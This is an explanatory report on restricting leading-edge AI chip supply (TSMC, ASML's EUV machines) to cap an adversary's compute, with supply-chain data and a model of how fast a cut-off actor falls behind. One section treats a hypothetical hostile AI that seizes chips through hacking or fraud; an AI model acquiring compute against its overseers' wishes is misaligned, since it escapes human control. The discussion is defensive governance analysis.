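# Concentrated chip manufacturing as a limit on an adversary's computing power

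## What is the proposed limit, and whom is it meant to hold back?

Controlling chip manufacturing is a proposed way to limit how powerful a dangerous AI developer or a dangerous AI system can become. AI systems run on specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. If the governments with influence over these two firms stopped deliveries to an adversary, the adversary would keep the chips it had but get no more, and its computing power would stop growing.

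The argument has four steps:

1. What an actor can do with AI depends on how much computing power it has.
2. To get more computing power, it needs new chips.
3. New chips of the best kind come from very few places.
4. Whoever controls those places can refuse to supply the adversary.

If all four hold, the controller can stop the adversary's computing power from growing by refusing to ship a product, and it doesn't need to be cleverer than the adversary to do so. That is most of the argument's appeal. People who worry about AI systems far more intelligent than humans tend to doubt that humans could outwit one, and a government may likewise doubt that it can out-research a rival with better engineers.

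The conclusion applies only to computing power, though, not to what an adversary achieves with it, because better software can get more from the same chips. A clever adversary can still smuggle chips, rent them through a front company, build its own factories or talk the controller out of the policy. The strength of the limit depends on how hard these things are to do.

### Compute, chips and fabs

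Computing power, usually called compute in this field, is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model does well on vast amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but run on a cluster of only a few. Serving millions of users, however, takes large data centres, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to inference. An actor short of compute therefore cannot train the largest models or run many copies of the models it has.

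There is good evidence that compute matters this much. Sastry and colleagues cite data showing that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Developers paid for that growth because performance improved along fairly smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as they added compute and data. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that the leading AI companies with available figures devoted between 54% and 62% of their spending to compute. Compute is not sufficient on its own, however, and some specialised systems do impressive things with little of it.

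Chips are made on silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia and Google, send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC is the leading foundry. Fabs differ by process node, the generation of chipmaking technology they use. Nodes have labels such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, which fit more transistors into the same area. The labels once gave the size of the smallest features on a chip, but they no longer match any physical feature. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge.

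Because chips vary a good deal in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out memory and communication between chips, which both matter for inference, and leaving them out can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

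### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

An actor's compute at a given moment is a stock, and the new chips it receives each month or year are a flow. The limit acts only on the flow, so a cut-off does not disable chips the adversary already has.

The AI compute sold each year is very large compared with the total sold before. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers through the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, the latest twelve months account for about 60% of all compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). So an actor that had kept pace with the world and then missed one year of deliveries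 would miss more compute than it had accumulated in all the years before.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, also judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because a few plants make nearly all the new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, argues that old chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them. In its view, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

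They seem right where the danger lies in a single training run or a single rogue system. If 50,000 chips were enough to do the damage, it would be no comfort that the rest of the world had 50 million. But some adversaries are dangerous because they are ahead of everyone else, or might get ahead. For them, what matters is their share of the world's chips, and cutting off their supply shrinks that share for as long as others keep buying.

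### Three adversaries

The most familiar adversary is a rival state, which has money, engineers, spies and an army, and can try to build its own fabs. The real evidence comes from China, whose access to advanced AI chips the United States has restricted since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. A controller mostly fears that a rival state will gain a relative advantage, such as a military or economic lead, so a limit on the rival's share of compute suits this case fairly well.

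A reckless developer is a company that presses on with dangerous systems despite warnings, perhaps because it expects its competitors to do the same. Such a company may own very few chips. Even the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. To cut off a developer that rents its compute, the controller has to act through its cloud providers. The government with authority over the company could also simply forbid the dangerous work, so the chip limit adds most where that government will not act or the company has moved out of its reach.

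Another adversary is a hostile AI, a system that pursues its own aims against human wishes and has gained control of the chips it runs on through hacking, fraud or human help. Such a system is easy to copy. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But every running copy needs hardware, which needs electricity, repair and eventually replacement. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with the mines, factories, fabs and robots to keep growing their own population without any human labour. Until AI reaches that point, a hostile system has to get new chips from an industry that people run.

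A limit on the supply of new chips is much less useful against an AI that already has a large stock and secure control of it, because that AI may not need many more. Sastry and colleagues remark that owners can easily expel hackers from their chips once they detect them, which is true if the owners notice in time and still control the power supply.

### Cutting off one actor, or everyone

A selective cut-off stops new chips or chipmaking equipment from reaching one actor while others keep buying. A general halt stops the production of AI chips for everyone.

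A selective cut-off shrinks an adversary's share of the world's compute, because everyone else's stock keeps growing. A general halt leaves that share roughly where it was, so an adversary that was in the lead stays there. But a general halt also caps the world's total compute. Under a selective cut-off the total keeps rising, which increases the chance that some other company trains the dangerous model or that a hostile AI finds more chips to steal.

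Export controls target particular countries, and Sastry and colleagues call denying them compute "negative redistribution". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) extends the approach to rogue actors and proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, by tracking them and keeping them out of the wrong hands. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use export controls to deny chips and manufacturing equipment to states outside a coalition led by the United States and China. Coalition members would continue making and using chips under inspection, but the largest training runs would be banned.

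The option closest to a general halt in Sastry and colleagues is a yearly quota on the AI compute that fabs may produce. They list its drawbacks as higher chip prices, opposition from chipmakers and less investment in new fabs. A quota would also give the government no say over who gets the chips. They sketch an alternative, a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most or all cutting-edge chips at market prices and release them at a pace of their choosing. This would preserve the incentive to build fabs, but it would slow AI progress rather than reverse it, because everyone would keep the compute they already had.

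Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its existing chips along with the supply chain, a country that stopped cooperating might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a dangerous project. They chose a much milder scheme, partly so that people could keep using today's AI.

### From brain emulation to compute governance

The idea predates the current AI boom. The pseudonymous writer Gwern set it out in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that dates largely from 2012. The essay concerned brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. Emulation would need enormous computing power, and therefore many more years of Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips. That trend depended on advanced fabs, which are expensive, few in number and open to state control, so regulating them worldwide could delay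 emulation. Gwern compared the industry to a bow tie, with many inputs on one side, many uses on the other and the fabs at the knot.

Some of the essay's best evidence comes from accidents. In December 2010 a power interruption of about 0.07 seconds stopped a Toshiba flash memory plant and cut world output for the quarter by 7.5%. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit the hub of a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing, and Gwern estimated that they delayed the fall in drive prices by two years. These cases are persuasive evidence about disruption that affects every buyer at once, but they are little help in judging whether a controller could withhold chips from one chosen buyer, who can look for a reseller.

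Gwern argued that states could carry out such a policy, but did not try to show that it was wise. Terrorists could not carry it out, because fabs are easy to guard and the industry would rebuild elsewhere. The United States had declined to attack the Soviet nuclear programme even when only the Americans had nuclear weapons, and Gwern considered the case for attacking fabs weaker in every way. Gwern also worried that the leading fabs might one day be in mainland China, beyond American reach. Another writer, Berglas, had already proposed a ban on faster chips, but later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

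Gwern thought that AI built from scratch might need far less computing power than emulation, so slower chips would make it more likely that AI came first. But AI turned out to need enormous amounts of computing power, and people now apply the essay's argument to it almost unchanged.

Sastry and colleagues gave that argument its standard modern form. The nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, asked which of the ingredients of AI a government could actually get hold of. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, and anyone can copy them once they are out. Compute is hardware, and it has four properties that make it easier to govern:

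- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters are hard to miss, though an owner could put one underground.
- It is excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, if need be by disconnecting it. The US government had no such option in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.
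- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody can measure the talent of a research team so neatly.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few firms dominate several of the steps.

Cutting off an adversary's chip supply depends mainly on excludability, meaning the ability to keep chips from particular users, and on the small number of chipmakers. Detecting and counting chips matter most for those already in circulation.

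The paper's authors differ over which measures are desirable, and they do not argue for cutting off access to chips. They warn that algorithmic progress weakens any limit on hardware and that a country denied chips has more reason to build its own industry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a later research agenda, accepts the case for using compute as a lever but leaves open whether blocking access to it would speed up algorithmic progress. A controller can withhold chips only while manufacturing is concentrated, and Sastry and colleagues treat that concentration as an empirical fact about the present industry that could change.

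## Why can so few firms make leading-edge AI chips?

Many companies contribute to making an AI chip, and at several stages only one to three firms in the world can do the work. Some of these firms make a machine or product that nobody else can build, while others get much better results than their competitors from the same machines.

### From a design to a finished package

Nvidia's Rubin is one of the most advanced AI chips of 2026. Nvidia's engineers lay out its billions of transistors with specialised design software, most of which is sold by three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens). Nvidia sends the layout to TSMC, which turns it into masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern for each layer of the chip.

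TSMC builds chips layer by layer on a blank silicon wafer. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another covers the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating supplied mainly by Japanese chemical companies. Then a lithography machine prints the mask's pattern on the resist with light. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film through the gaps. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make much of the deposition and etching equipment. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a 3 nm wafer goes through thousands of steps, including about 70 rounds of lithography.

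The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. The last major stage, advanced packaging, joins the processor dies and the memory stacks into one device. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is the standard one for AI chips.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared these markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In HBM, SK Hynix has a share of about 57% and the other two firms have 22% and 21%, which gives an HHI of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by this score shows that the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal-sized firms.

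| Step | Share of the leading suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 |
| Silicon wafers | 90%, five firms | not available |
| Chipmaking equipment, all types | 70%, five firms | not available |
| EUV lithography machines | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic chips | 92%, Taiwan | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, SK Hynix | 4,174 |
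| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | about 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |

These are mostly market figures for 2025. The index for the use of frontier AI models is only about 1,150. Concentration does not always favor the West. Akimitsu's index for gallium, a metal used in some chips, is 9,804, because China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. China has already restricted gallium exports.

The 92% for Taiwan is the weakest number in the table, because Akimitsu takes it from research published in 2021. TSMC now makes 4 nm chips in Arizona. Zhang Yaqi, in *TSMC Earnings Call*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 results, writes that TSMC is fitting out a second Arizona fab and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. Samsung makes leading-edge chips in South Korea, and Intel makes them in Arizona. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese start-up, produced its first 2 nm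 test transistors in 2025 and set 2027 as its date for volume production. Taiwan's share is therefore probably below 92% today. A more recent-looking figure, the "roughly 90 percent" for TSMC in CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), comes from a 2024 article, so it doesn't settle the matter either. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington.)

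The shift away from Taiwan is slow, though. Zheng Xutong (2026), in *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a Record High*, reports that TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six elsewhere, so about 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan. As of January 2026, AI chip wafers made in Arizona also had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

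A cut-off depends on whether cooperating governments can restrict every capable supplier, not on whether production is in one place or one company. More production by Samsung, Intel or Rapidus would lower the HHI and increase the number of governments that have to agree. But it would not give an adversary a supplier of its own, because all three companies are based in the United States or allied countries.

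### How an EUV machine prints a circuit

The finest detail a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a factor that reflects how well the rest of the process works. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print features as small as about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and usually have an NA of 0.33, so at the same k they can print features of about 12 nm. Chipmakers can get below the DUV limit by printing one layer in several passes, but this takes longer and lowers yield.

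Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm is hard to produce. The machine releases tiny droplets of molten tin and hits each one with a laser, three times in the current design, according to Patel. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it so strongly that it gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, according to Enverus, an energy analytics firm.

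Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine cannot use lenses. Curved mirrors collect the light and direct it to the mask, which is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern on it. More mirrors then shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, but still reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections less than 3% would be left, so the source has to be very powerful. Air also absorbs EUV light, so the machine keeps the light's whole path in a vacuum.

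The machine exposes the wafer one 26-by-33-millimetre field at a time. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the light scans across, with accelerations of about nine times gravity, according to Patel. Then the wafer shifts and the machine prints the next field. Each new layer must align with those below to within about 3 nm.

ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, but some of the most difficult parts come from one supplier each. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, in which ASML holds a 24.9% stake, makes the mirrors. Trumpf, also in Germany, makes the laser, and Cymer, an ASML-owned company in San Diego, makes the light source that uses it. Patel says the wider supply chain has more than ten thousand members and that probably fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make the mirrors. A government that wanted to copy the machine would also have to learn to make what these suppliers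 make.

ASML started developing EUV lithography in the 1990s, and chipmakers did not use it in high volume until around 2020. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for the work, because they needed the machine and could not build it themselves. The light source caused much of the delay. Sacra's *EUV power drives ASML vulnerabilities* gives its power as 1 watt in a 2010 prototype and 250 watts in the machines ready for volume production in 2018. Nikon and Canon, which led the lithography market before ASML, never brought an EUV machine to market.

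### Why buying the machines is not enough

TSMC's lead depends on more than equipment, since Samsung and Intel also buy EUV machines from ASML and have not caught up. Intel is behind even though it received the first of ASML's newer High-NA machines, which have an NA of 0.55, in 2023. TSMC does not plan to use these machines until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and the cost low enough.

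TSMC's advantage is its experience. A process with thousands of steps has an enormous number of settings, and each can spoil the wafer in combination with others. Engineers find out which combinations work by running wafers, looking for defects and tracing the causes. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. A new owner of the same machines would have to learn most of it from scratch.

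The benefit shows up in the yield, the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer, and

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose that an experienced fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a beginner has 0.5. For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the yields are 90% and 61%, so the beginner has a business of sorts. For an AI die of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that an EUV machine can print in one field, they are 45% and less than 2%. The model is too harsh on AI chips, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processor blocks in use. But large dies do punish an inexperienced fab much more than small ones do, and the leading AI chips use very large dies.

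Learning also takes time. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new node, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. The fab alone takes two to three years to build. TSMC has budgeted $60–64 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for advanced processes. It can afford this because it already has the customers: its second-quarter revenue was $40.2 billion, at a gross margin of 67.7%.

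A new foundry lacks the customers and revenue it needs to compete. According to Stratechery, getting a chip design to work on a new manufacturing process takes years, so a company that leaves TSMC risks a late or faulty product to save money on a part that makes up a small share of its system's cost. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are investments in plant, which it has to pay for whether or not orders arrive. It needs orders to pay for its fabs and improve its yields, but it doesn't get orders until its yields are good. These pressures were harsher in the memory industry, where, according to CNAS, repeated gluts bankrupted one producer after another and reduced the field from more than 20 significant firms in the 1990s to three today.

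Tesla and SpaceX, both led by Elon Musk, have started a project called Terafab to make their own chips. Zheng reports that in October 2026, Wei said TSMC was in talks with the two companies about working together and that TSMC would have to run any joint fab. They had not reached a deal at that point, but the talks suggest that even a very well-funded entrant may need the incumbent's help.

Even so, an adversary might learn to make advanced chips. TSMC's commercial rivals have to make a profit, but a state may be willing to throw away most of its wafers for years, though it would still need wafers, machines and time to learn.

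### How many machines, and how much computing power?

ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, along with about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines. It planned to increase capacity for both by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028, which would allow about 85 EUV machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed even this capacity. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company now wants to go beyond the planned increase for 2028 and that some customers have asked about orders for 2030.

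In March, Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with aggressive expansion. ASML's plans would reach that rate about two years sooner. Patel is surely right that nobody can double the output of Zeiss mirrors overnight, but the limit on production seems less strict than it did in March.

Patel also worked out how many EUV machines it takes to supply AI chips. One gigawatt of Rubin chips, measured by the electricity their data centres draw, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million passes. An EUV machine that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time manages about 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of new chips each year takes about three and a half machines. A gigawatt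 would power about 800,000 H100s, not counting cooling, and Rubin chips do more arithmetic per watt.

The result depends heavily on the machine's speed. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* assumes 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure. At that speed, one machine would support about 0.9 gigawatts a year. Rated speeds are based on a modest dose of light, and the finest patterns need more, so actual output is probably between the two figures.

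On either figure, an adversary with just ten EUV machines could in principle make between 3 and 9 gigawatts of AI chips a year, if it could also carry out every other step of production. A controller therefore has to keep even a handful from reaching the adversary. The machines are hard to smuggle, though. Each costs $300–400 million and travels in pieces on many planes, and Patel says that reassembling and testing it at the customer's site takes many months.

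The machines are also cheap compared with the data centres they make possible. Patel's three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, and a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. Akimitsu applies a standard result from economics, that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. If one gigawatt bears the full price of its machines, θ is 2.4%. The real share is far lower, since the machines last for years and serve many gigawatts. AI companies would barely notice if ASML doubled its prices, but if it stopped deliveries, they couldn't replace the machines at any price for at least several years. A tax or a high price would therefore do little to restrain a well-funded adversary, and a controller would have to refuse the sale.

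### The shortage of 2026

For most of the AI boom, the companies buying AI chips took manufacturing capacity from other products by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers for wafers and memory. By 2026, much less of that capacity was left to take. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines went from about 70% of planned capacity in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. TSMC had sold its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and customers had booked a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began.

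Chips and memory are in short supply because TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. TSMC feared building fabs for orders that might vanish, and Wei admitted in January 2026 to being "very nervous" even about the larger budget it had adopted by then. Memory is also short because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and computers.

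TSMC now has to reduce one customer's allocation to give another more chips. Patel says that when Google asked for more wafers, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Analysts also cut their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because packaging capacity was short. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, Wei insists that TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers. But CNAS writes that TSMC reserves capacity for buyers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

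Nvidia faced a similar choice in March 2026. After uncertainty over regulation stalled its sales of H200 chips to China, it moved the manufacturing capacity to Rubin chips for American buyers. CNAS, which favours tight controls on China, concludes that every chip sold there is one fewer for the United States and its allies. This is roughly right during a shortage. The exchange is not exactly one for one, because TSMC makes the H200's processor on its 5 nm family of processes and Rubin's on its 3 nm process, so a wafer slot for one can't be used directly for the other. But both chips need HBM and packaging, and TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work.

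The shortage makes a selective cut-off easier to sustain, because a supplier that turns away one customer can sell the same capacity to another and loses little. In a glut, it would lose the sale and have a strong motive to lobby against the rule. The same is true of ASML while its orders exceed its output. This advantage may not last, since TSMC and ASML are both expanding. Wei said in April that supply could not meet demand until 2027. By October, according to Zheng, Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded.

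### Other ways to print a chip

ASML's monopoly would matter less if chipmakers had another way to print fine patterns. Since 2023, Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine that presses a patterned mould into the resist like a stamp, so it needs no EUV source or Zeiss mirrors. Canon says it can print lines of 14 nm, fine enough for the 5 nm node. But the mould touches the wafer, so dirt or damage on the mould can repeat in one die after another, and aligning dozens of layers this way is difficult. The method suits memory chips, which can tolerate more defects, better than large AI processors.

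Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to use X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It went public with its plans in October 2025, with more than $100 million in funding and pictures of very fine test patterns made with X-rays from a particle accelerator. IBM worked on X-ray lithography for years in the 1980s and 1990s before giving it up. Good test patterns are only an early step, because a production machine has to print them quickly, with few defects and in line with the layers below. ASML needed well over a decade to get from its first EUV prototypes to high-volume use.

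Other inventors want to replace only the light source. Sacra sees generating enough light as ASML's biggest weak point. The American company xLight proposes to generate EUV light with a free-electron laser, a type of particle accelerator, and supply several lithography machines at once. In December 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $150 million in the company. The laser would supply light to ASML's machines, so if it works, it would probably make them more productive and leave ASML's monopoly on the rest of the machine intact.

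Canon is Japanese, and Substrate and xLight are American, so their governments could put their products under the same export controls as ASML's. The greater danger to the limit on an adversary's computing power is that one of these companies shows that a much simpler machine can make leading-edge chips. Even if an adversary could never buy that machine, it would be far easier to copy than an EUV machine.

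## How fast would an adversary fall behind if its supply of new chips stopped?

An adversary that can't get new chips falls behind because some of its chips fail each year and everyone else keeps buying more. At recent rates of growth, the buying matters far more than the failures, and the adversary's compute would halve relative to everyone else's about every nine months.

### A model with two stocks

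The adversary's compute and everyone else's need one equation each:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 − d)^t

W(t) = W₀ × g^t

C₀ is the adversary's stock of compute when deliveries stop, and C(t) is what it has left after t years. The symbol d is the fraction of its chips that fail each year. W₀ and W(t) are everyone else's stock at the same two moments, and g is the factor by which that stock grows each year, after allowing for failures. Dividing C(t) by W(t) gives the adversary's compute as a fraction of everyone else's:

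C(t) / W(t) = (C₀ / W₀) × ((1 − d) / g)^t

The ratio shrinks by the same factor every year, whatever its starting value, so a larger initial stock gives the adversary more time but doesn't slow the decline. If g is 2.5 and no chips fail, an adversary that starts with ten times as many chips reaches any given ratio only two and a half years later.

In the model, the cut-off takes effect at once and no chips leak through. Neither would be quite true in practice, so the results below are the best a controller could hope for.

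Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips have risen as more data came in. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* counted about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. It estimated that about 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. With a six-month delay, the figure is about 12 million.

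The growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and estimated that they grew about 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But that average includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release, when sales grew roughly sixfold in one year. Since 2024, they have grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia records sales of its Rubin chips.

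These are growth rates for sales, but g is the growth rate of the stock. The two are equal when sales grow steadily. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes a while to slow too. In 2025, for example, the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024, but the stock tripled because it had been so small at the start of the year. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, g will settle at about 2.5, and a g of 3.3 now looks too high.

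### One million H100s against fifteen million

Suppose an actor has 1 million H100e when its supply stops and everyone else combined has 15 million. The ratio of its computing power to everyone else's then starts at 6.7%. A leading AI company was in roughly this position at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e at that time and Meta's frontier AI division about 1 million.

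| Growth of everyone else's stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2 years, with a tenth of chips failing each year | Time for the ratio to halve, without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 7 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 9 months |
| 1.7 times a year | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 16 months |
| General halt | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | never |

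The slowest growth rate in the table comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean split the growth of compute into better chips, at 1.35 times a year, and more chips, at 1.65 times a year, which together give about 2.25 times a year. After 2027, Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow the growth in chip output to about 1.25 times a year, which would reduce total growth to about 1.7 times a year (1.35 × 1.25).

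So far the forecast has been a little low. Dean expected a world total of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI counted 20 million at the end of 2025, and growth of about 2.6 times in 2026 would bring the total to roughly 52 million. Wafers became scarce sooner than Dean expected, but the shortage has not yet slowed growth to anywhere near 1.7 times.

A slump in spending could slow the actor's decline relative to everyone else. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that its rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue after 2026. If everyone else's purchases stayed at their 2025 level of about 13 million H100e a year, the stock would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of multiplying. The actor's ratio would then be 2.4% after two years and 1.2% after five. The actor would still fall behind, but it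 would have much longer to find another source of chips.

Chip failures make little difference to these ratios. If a tenth of the actor's chips fail each year, the effect is the same as raising g from 2.5 to 2.8, a difference well within the uncertainty about growth.

The model also indicates how much leakage a controller can tolerate. The actor needs only 100,000 H100e in the first year to replace a tenth of its chips. To hold its ratio at 6.7% while everyone else's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it needs 1.5 million in the first year and 3.75 million in the second, plus replacements. A modest smuggling operation could therefore keep the actor's stock from shrinking, but it would barely slow the fall in its ratio.

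By the same arithmetic, the actor would recover quickly once a cut-off ended. Suppose that it gets nothing for two years and then goes back to buying at its old rate, one H100e for every 15 that others buy. With g at 2.5, its ratio climbs from 1.1% to 4.4% within a year, because that year's new chips outnumber all the old ones. Most of the effect of two years of enforcement would therefore disappear in one year, unless the controller or its allies had used their lead to achieve something permanent in the meantime.

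### Which competitor, and which kind of compute?

If the danger is that an adversary overtakes the leading AI company, the adversary's stock of chips should be compared with that company's rather than with the world total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its compute in each of the two previous years. An adversary with 1 million H100e would start at 57% of OpenAI's level and fall to 3.6% after two years if OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute annually.

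OpenAI can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute each year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the world's compute. From then on, their growth would depend almost entirely on how fast the industry makes chips, and the adversary would fall behind them at about the same rate as it falls behind everyone else.

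The estimate also depends on the unit used. Capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If everyone else's stock grew at that rate, the example actor's ratio would fall to 0.3% in two years. This may exaggerate the gap, because an adversary could copy any part of the gain that came from better software. But it can't add memory or faster connections to its existing chips, so H100e probably understates how quickly old hardware falls behind at running agents.

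### When everyone stops buying

In a general halt every stock shrinks as chips fail. If they fail at the same rate everywhere, the failures cancel out:

C(t) / W(t) = C₀(1 − d)^t / W₀(1 − d)^t = C₀ / W₀

The actor with 1 million H100e keeps its 6.7% share for as long as a general halt lasts. If a tenth of all chips fail each year, it has 810,000 H100e left after two years, the same as under a selective cut-off. The rest of the world has about 12 million H100e after two years of a general halt, but about 94 million after two years of a selective cut-off with g at 2.5. A controller choosing between the two is deciding whether those extra 82 million H100e should exist, which depends on who would own them.

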